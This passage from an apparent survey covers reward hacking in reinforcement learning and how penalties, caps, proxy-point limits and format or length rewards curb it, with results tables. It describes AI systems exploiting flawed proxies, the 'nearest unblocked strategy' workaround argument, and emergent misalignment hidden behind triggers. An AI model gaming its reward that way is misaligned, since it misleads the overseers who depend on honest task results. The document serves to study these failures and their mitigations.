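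Laidlaw and colleagues tested limits on drift in five settings. Besides traffic, one policy set pandemic lockdown levels with a proxy that ignored political consequences, and another dosed insulin with a proxy that prioritized low treatment costs. A chatbot was trained on a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward. In a simple grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, but its proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds (higher is better).

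| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy did far worse than the base policy without a limit, but better than it with the χ² penalty. The penalty therefore stopped these exploits, and no equally harmful one replaced them, since a replacement would have lowered the true reward.

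The usual KL penalty, which compares action probabilities, prevented the disasters but gave essentially no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes a policy's action probabilities, but over time it can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy penalizes that drift directly. For the chatbot, the two kinds of measure are equivalent because each answer is a single decision.

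*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which a real designer can't see. It also finds that the penalized policies still visited some situations the base policy had never reached. The method uses a second network to estimate occupancy, and that network was trained too little to flag these situations. Giving that network more training greatly reduced the visits.

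Their own method trains the policy for the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. This again produces a penalty on drift, weighted by √(1−r²)/r relative to the proxy. The weight is 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 3.2 when r is 0.3, so a poor proxy needs a much tighter limit. The resulting policies had better worst-case returns and stayed competitive on the true reward. However, the worst-case returns don't cover the riskiest behavior, because the evaluation left out runs in which a policy reached situations the base policy never did and reported the frequency of those runs separately.

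### Rare answers with enormous scores

A policy can also stay very close to its starting point and still exploit a proxy if a few answers have extremely high scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this for the KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If training raises their frequency to one in a thousand, the average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02, because the other 999 in every thousand answers haven't changed. If those rare high scores are errors of the scoring program, the model is no better for users than before.

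Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can satisfy a KL constraint but defeat its purpose whenever the scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy then has an average score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. The KL penalty works much better if the errors and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed. In that case, the best policy's true quality keeps rising as the designer relaxes the penalty, provided that quality has no upper bound.

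A χ² penalty would be large for the policy in the example, whose χ² divergence is about a million. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the reference policy's, while χ² grows with the ratio itself.

Kwa and colleagues checked for such tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, using random text and answers from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. The best text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would give a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. So the exploit wasn't available in the models they tested, although they expect that errors in future reward models could be heavy-tailed.

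Capping the reward prevents a policy from raising its average reward much through rare exploits. If a right answer gets the maximum reward of 1, an exploit used in one answer out of a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) caps learned rewards by using as the reward the estimated probability that people would prefer the model's answer to a reference answer. It attributes its stable training to this cap. A cap doesn't prevent exploits that work often and add a little reward each time.

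### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a site about AI alignment and mathematics, gives the general argument for expecting workarounds. In its main example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It then considers giving them cocaine or a new drug that isn't penalized, paying humans to administer heroin, and running an advertising campaign to encourage voluntary use. Each penalty rules out one plan without changing the goal, so the next-best plan is similar to the one ruled out.

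The argument has three premises:

1. The system searches for whatever best achieves its goal. If a plan serves the goal and a penalty blocks it, a similar plan may serve the goal too.
2. The range of possible plans is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the similar ones.
3. The designers haven't managed to specify everything they value, so the goal still ranks some bad outcomes highly.

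Arbital gives examples where a premise fails. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can check every square and confirm that none is a near-copy of the center, so banning the center leaves no loophole. Chess has too many positions to check, but a program can identify exactly which final positions count as wins, so the designer doesn't have to keep adding patches.

In the delivery robot example, the choice of constraint affects these premises. Suppose a designer masks the short route, and a nearby alley also earns 10 per delivery but causes a slip on 1.5% of trips. The alley averages 9.55, compared with 8 for the long route, so the robot takes the alley and slips more often than it did before the mask.

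A cap of zero slips limits the harm itself, so nobody has to list the dangerous routes. The second premise therefore no longer matters, and the third is false for slips. The robot takes the long route. But if the alley were safe for the robot and ran through a playground, the cap would not help, because the cost signal doesn't include frightened children.

Alternatively, the designer can stop rewarding speed. If every delivery earns 8, the short route averages 7.72, the alley 7.58 and the long route 8. Nothing then rewards the robot for finding a substitute, so there is no longer a tempting policy in the earlier sense, and the first premise gives no reason to expect trouble.

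*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes another approach, in which a system learns the general rule behind its designers' patches. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, the designers could have it learn not to break vases instead of adding a patch for each color. A commenter notes that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which favors "don't break vases" over a list of colors. The reply is that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the data better than the goal they intended. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with it.

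In comments on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of the argument, but he thought a system that maximizes a flawed goal while avoiding a list of exceptions looked hopeless for many reasons. He therefore expected reasonable developers to build a different kind of system. Arbital itself recommends having AIs choose among approved kinds of plan instead of among everything that isn't banned.

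A model that learns to exploit its reward on one task may also misbehave on others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites several studies of this *emergent misalignment*, including one by Anthropic on reward hacking in production training. It also cites work on *inoculation prompting*, which instructs a model to misbehave during training with the aim of making it behave better afterwards. The instruction permits a shortcut that would otherwise be forbidden, though the model is rewarded for taking it either way. *Conditional misalignment* warns that common interventions can hide the problem behind contextual triggers, so a test without the trigger would miss it.

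### Stopping before the reward misleads

If increasing a proxy reward helps only up to a point, a designer can try to stop increasing it at that point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its words matched the real reply, and the other measured whether its line had the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety.

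As training increased either reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately, and using that pair as limits gave better results.

They then compared several ways of using these points. One maximized both rewards but capped each at its proxy point. Two others made closeness to the starting model the objective and required each reward to be either at least or exactly at its proxy point. These two had the best evaluation scores over five seeds. The capped version stayed within its limits but did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. It also gives the policy an incentive to raise each reward all the way to the limit, whereas in the two better versions, a policy that has reached its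 targets gains only by staying close to the starting model.

The limits had to be accurate. Setting them 10% lower made the score level off early, and setting them 10% higher let training run past the useful range. With three times as much training, the version with exact targets was more stable than ordinary PPO. No new exploit visibly replaced the ones the limits had prevented, but the same evaluation score was used both to choose the limits and to judge the result, so a workaround that didn't affect that score would have gone unnoticed.

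Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also got strong results by adjusting the limits during a single run, which was twice as long as the others but used much less computation in total. This still required regular access to the evaluation score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the proxy-point method to a single learned reward model, locating the point several times and using the most conservative value.

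### Rewards for the form of an answer

Developers of reasoning models often add a reward for following the answer format or a penalty for length. These soft constraints on form are useful for studying workarounds because correctness is easy to check separately.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a model that earned points for format while getting the problems wrong. The guide's solution is to count format only when the answer is right. If format is worth 0.2 and a right answer is worth 1, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.2 when the two scores are added and 0 when they are multiplied.

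*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for mathematics, finding that simple added format rewards often worked best and complicated rules did harm. The two papers may be describing different stages of training. *What Broke & Why* discusses the start, when a model that solves almost nothing can earn little reward except for format. Once a model often gets the answer right, the format reward matters less. Some systems don't need a separate format reward. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model to reason in rounds, each of which needs a readable summary of the last. A badly formatted summary ends the attempt, so the reward for solving the task already enforces the format.

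One of the harmful rules in *PrAg-PO* required fewer than 70 characters after the final answer. It was meant to stop models from continuing with gibberish, but it could cause early training collapse and substantially reduce performance.

A model can also stop giving answers in the required format. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model on 320 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, while the average number of citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61. The trained model's properly formatted answers were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but there were only about 35 of them. The training may therefore have left the model's legal ability intact and changed only whether it committed to an answer.

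### Penalties for length

A plain length penalty treats all short answers alike. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why this is a problem for a model that runs on phones and predicts what a shopper will search for. An answer may be short because the shopper's intent is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular search without looking at the shopper's history. A target length is no better, since the model can reach it by padding its reasoning with repetition. In training with a fixed penalty, the model went through a phase of short, direct answers, but the continued penalty then cut its reasoning too quickly for it to keep basing its answers on the evidence.

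The report's alternative compares lengths only among answers to the same prompt that have passed a quality check. At least two must pass, and the program that scores quality isn't given the length of the reasoning. The model is penalized for exceeding a length budget based on the shorter acceptable answers, but gets no extra reward for going far below it.

Restricting the length reward to correct answers is a simpler version of this idea. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared it with a length reward for all answers, with everything else the same. When wrong answers could earn the length reward, a short wrong answer could earn about as much reward as a long correct one, and the model's outputs got longer. Restricting the length reward to correct answers made the outputs shorter and more accurate.

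Even then, a penalty can fall too heavily on hard problems. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) names this as one of two reasons why adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often lowers performance. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, designed a penalty that fades as answers grow. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer of n tokens earns

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{n^{\gamma}}$$

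where α and γ are settings of the penalty. With α at 4 and γ at 0.5, shortening an answer from 600 tokens to 300 adds 0.07 to the reward, but going from 10,000 to 7,000 adds less than 0.01.

They trained two reasoning models on 3,200 grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and tested them on these and on harder mathematics. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in parentheses. The middle column shows an earlier method that rescales lengths within each problem, so it penalizes length equally on easy and difficult problems.

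| Model and test | Original | Equal pressure | Fading penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 76.5% (720) | 85.4% (702) | 86.3% (411) |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 82.9% (5,446) | 83.2% (3,641) | 85.1% (3,606) |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 27.7% (15,643) | 33.3% (15,087) | 33.7% (13,327) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.6% (1,629) | 89.2% (226) | 90.1% (218) |
| 7B, MATH500 | 92.4% (4,141) | 90.7% (2,329) | 91.3% (1,906) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 54.7% (12,816) | 48.7% (9,721) | 55.7% (9,056) |

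On the hardest test, equal pressure lowered the larger model's accuracy by 6 points, while the fading penalty saved more tokens without lowering accuracy. On easy problems, both methods shortened that model's answers by more than 85% and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The smaller model became more accurate, but the practice in mathematics may explain the gain, since there was no comparison with the same training without the penalty.

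In one example, the original model used 265 tokens on an arithmetic problem about a car wash, working it out once in its reasoning and again in its answer. A model trained with the penalty worked it out only once, in 54 tokens. Here the penalty removed repetition, which was its purpose.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) targets the penalty more precisely by estimating how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of the right answer and penalizing the least useful steps most. Reasoning became 56.3% shorter on average, while accuracy rose by 4.3% relative to the original model.

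A length penalty can also close an existing exploit. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained a model on general questions with a reward that the model could raise by writing longer answers. Without a penalty, the answers grew quickly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, the answers were shorter, and their length grew together with that of the reasoning.
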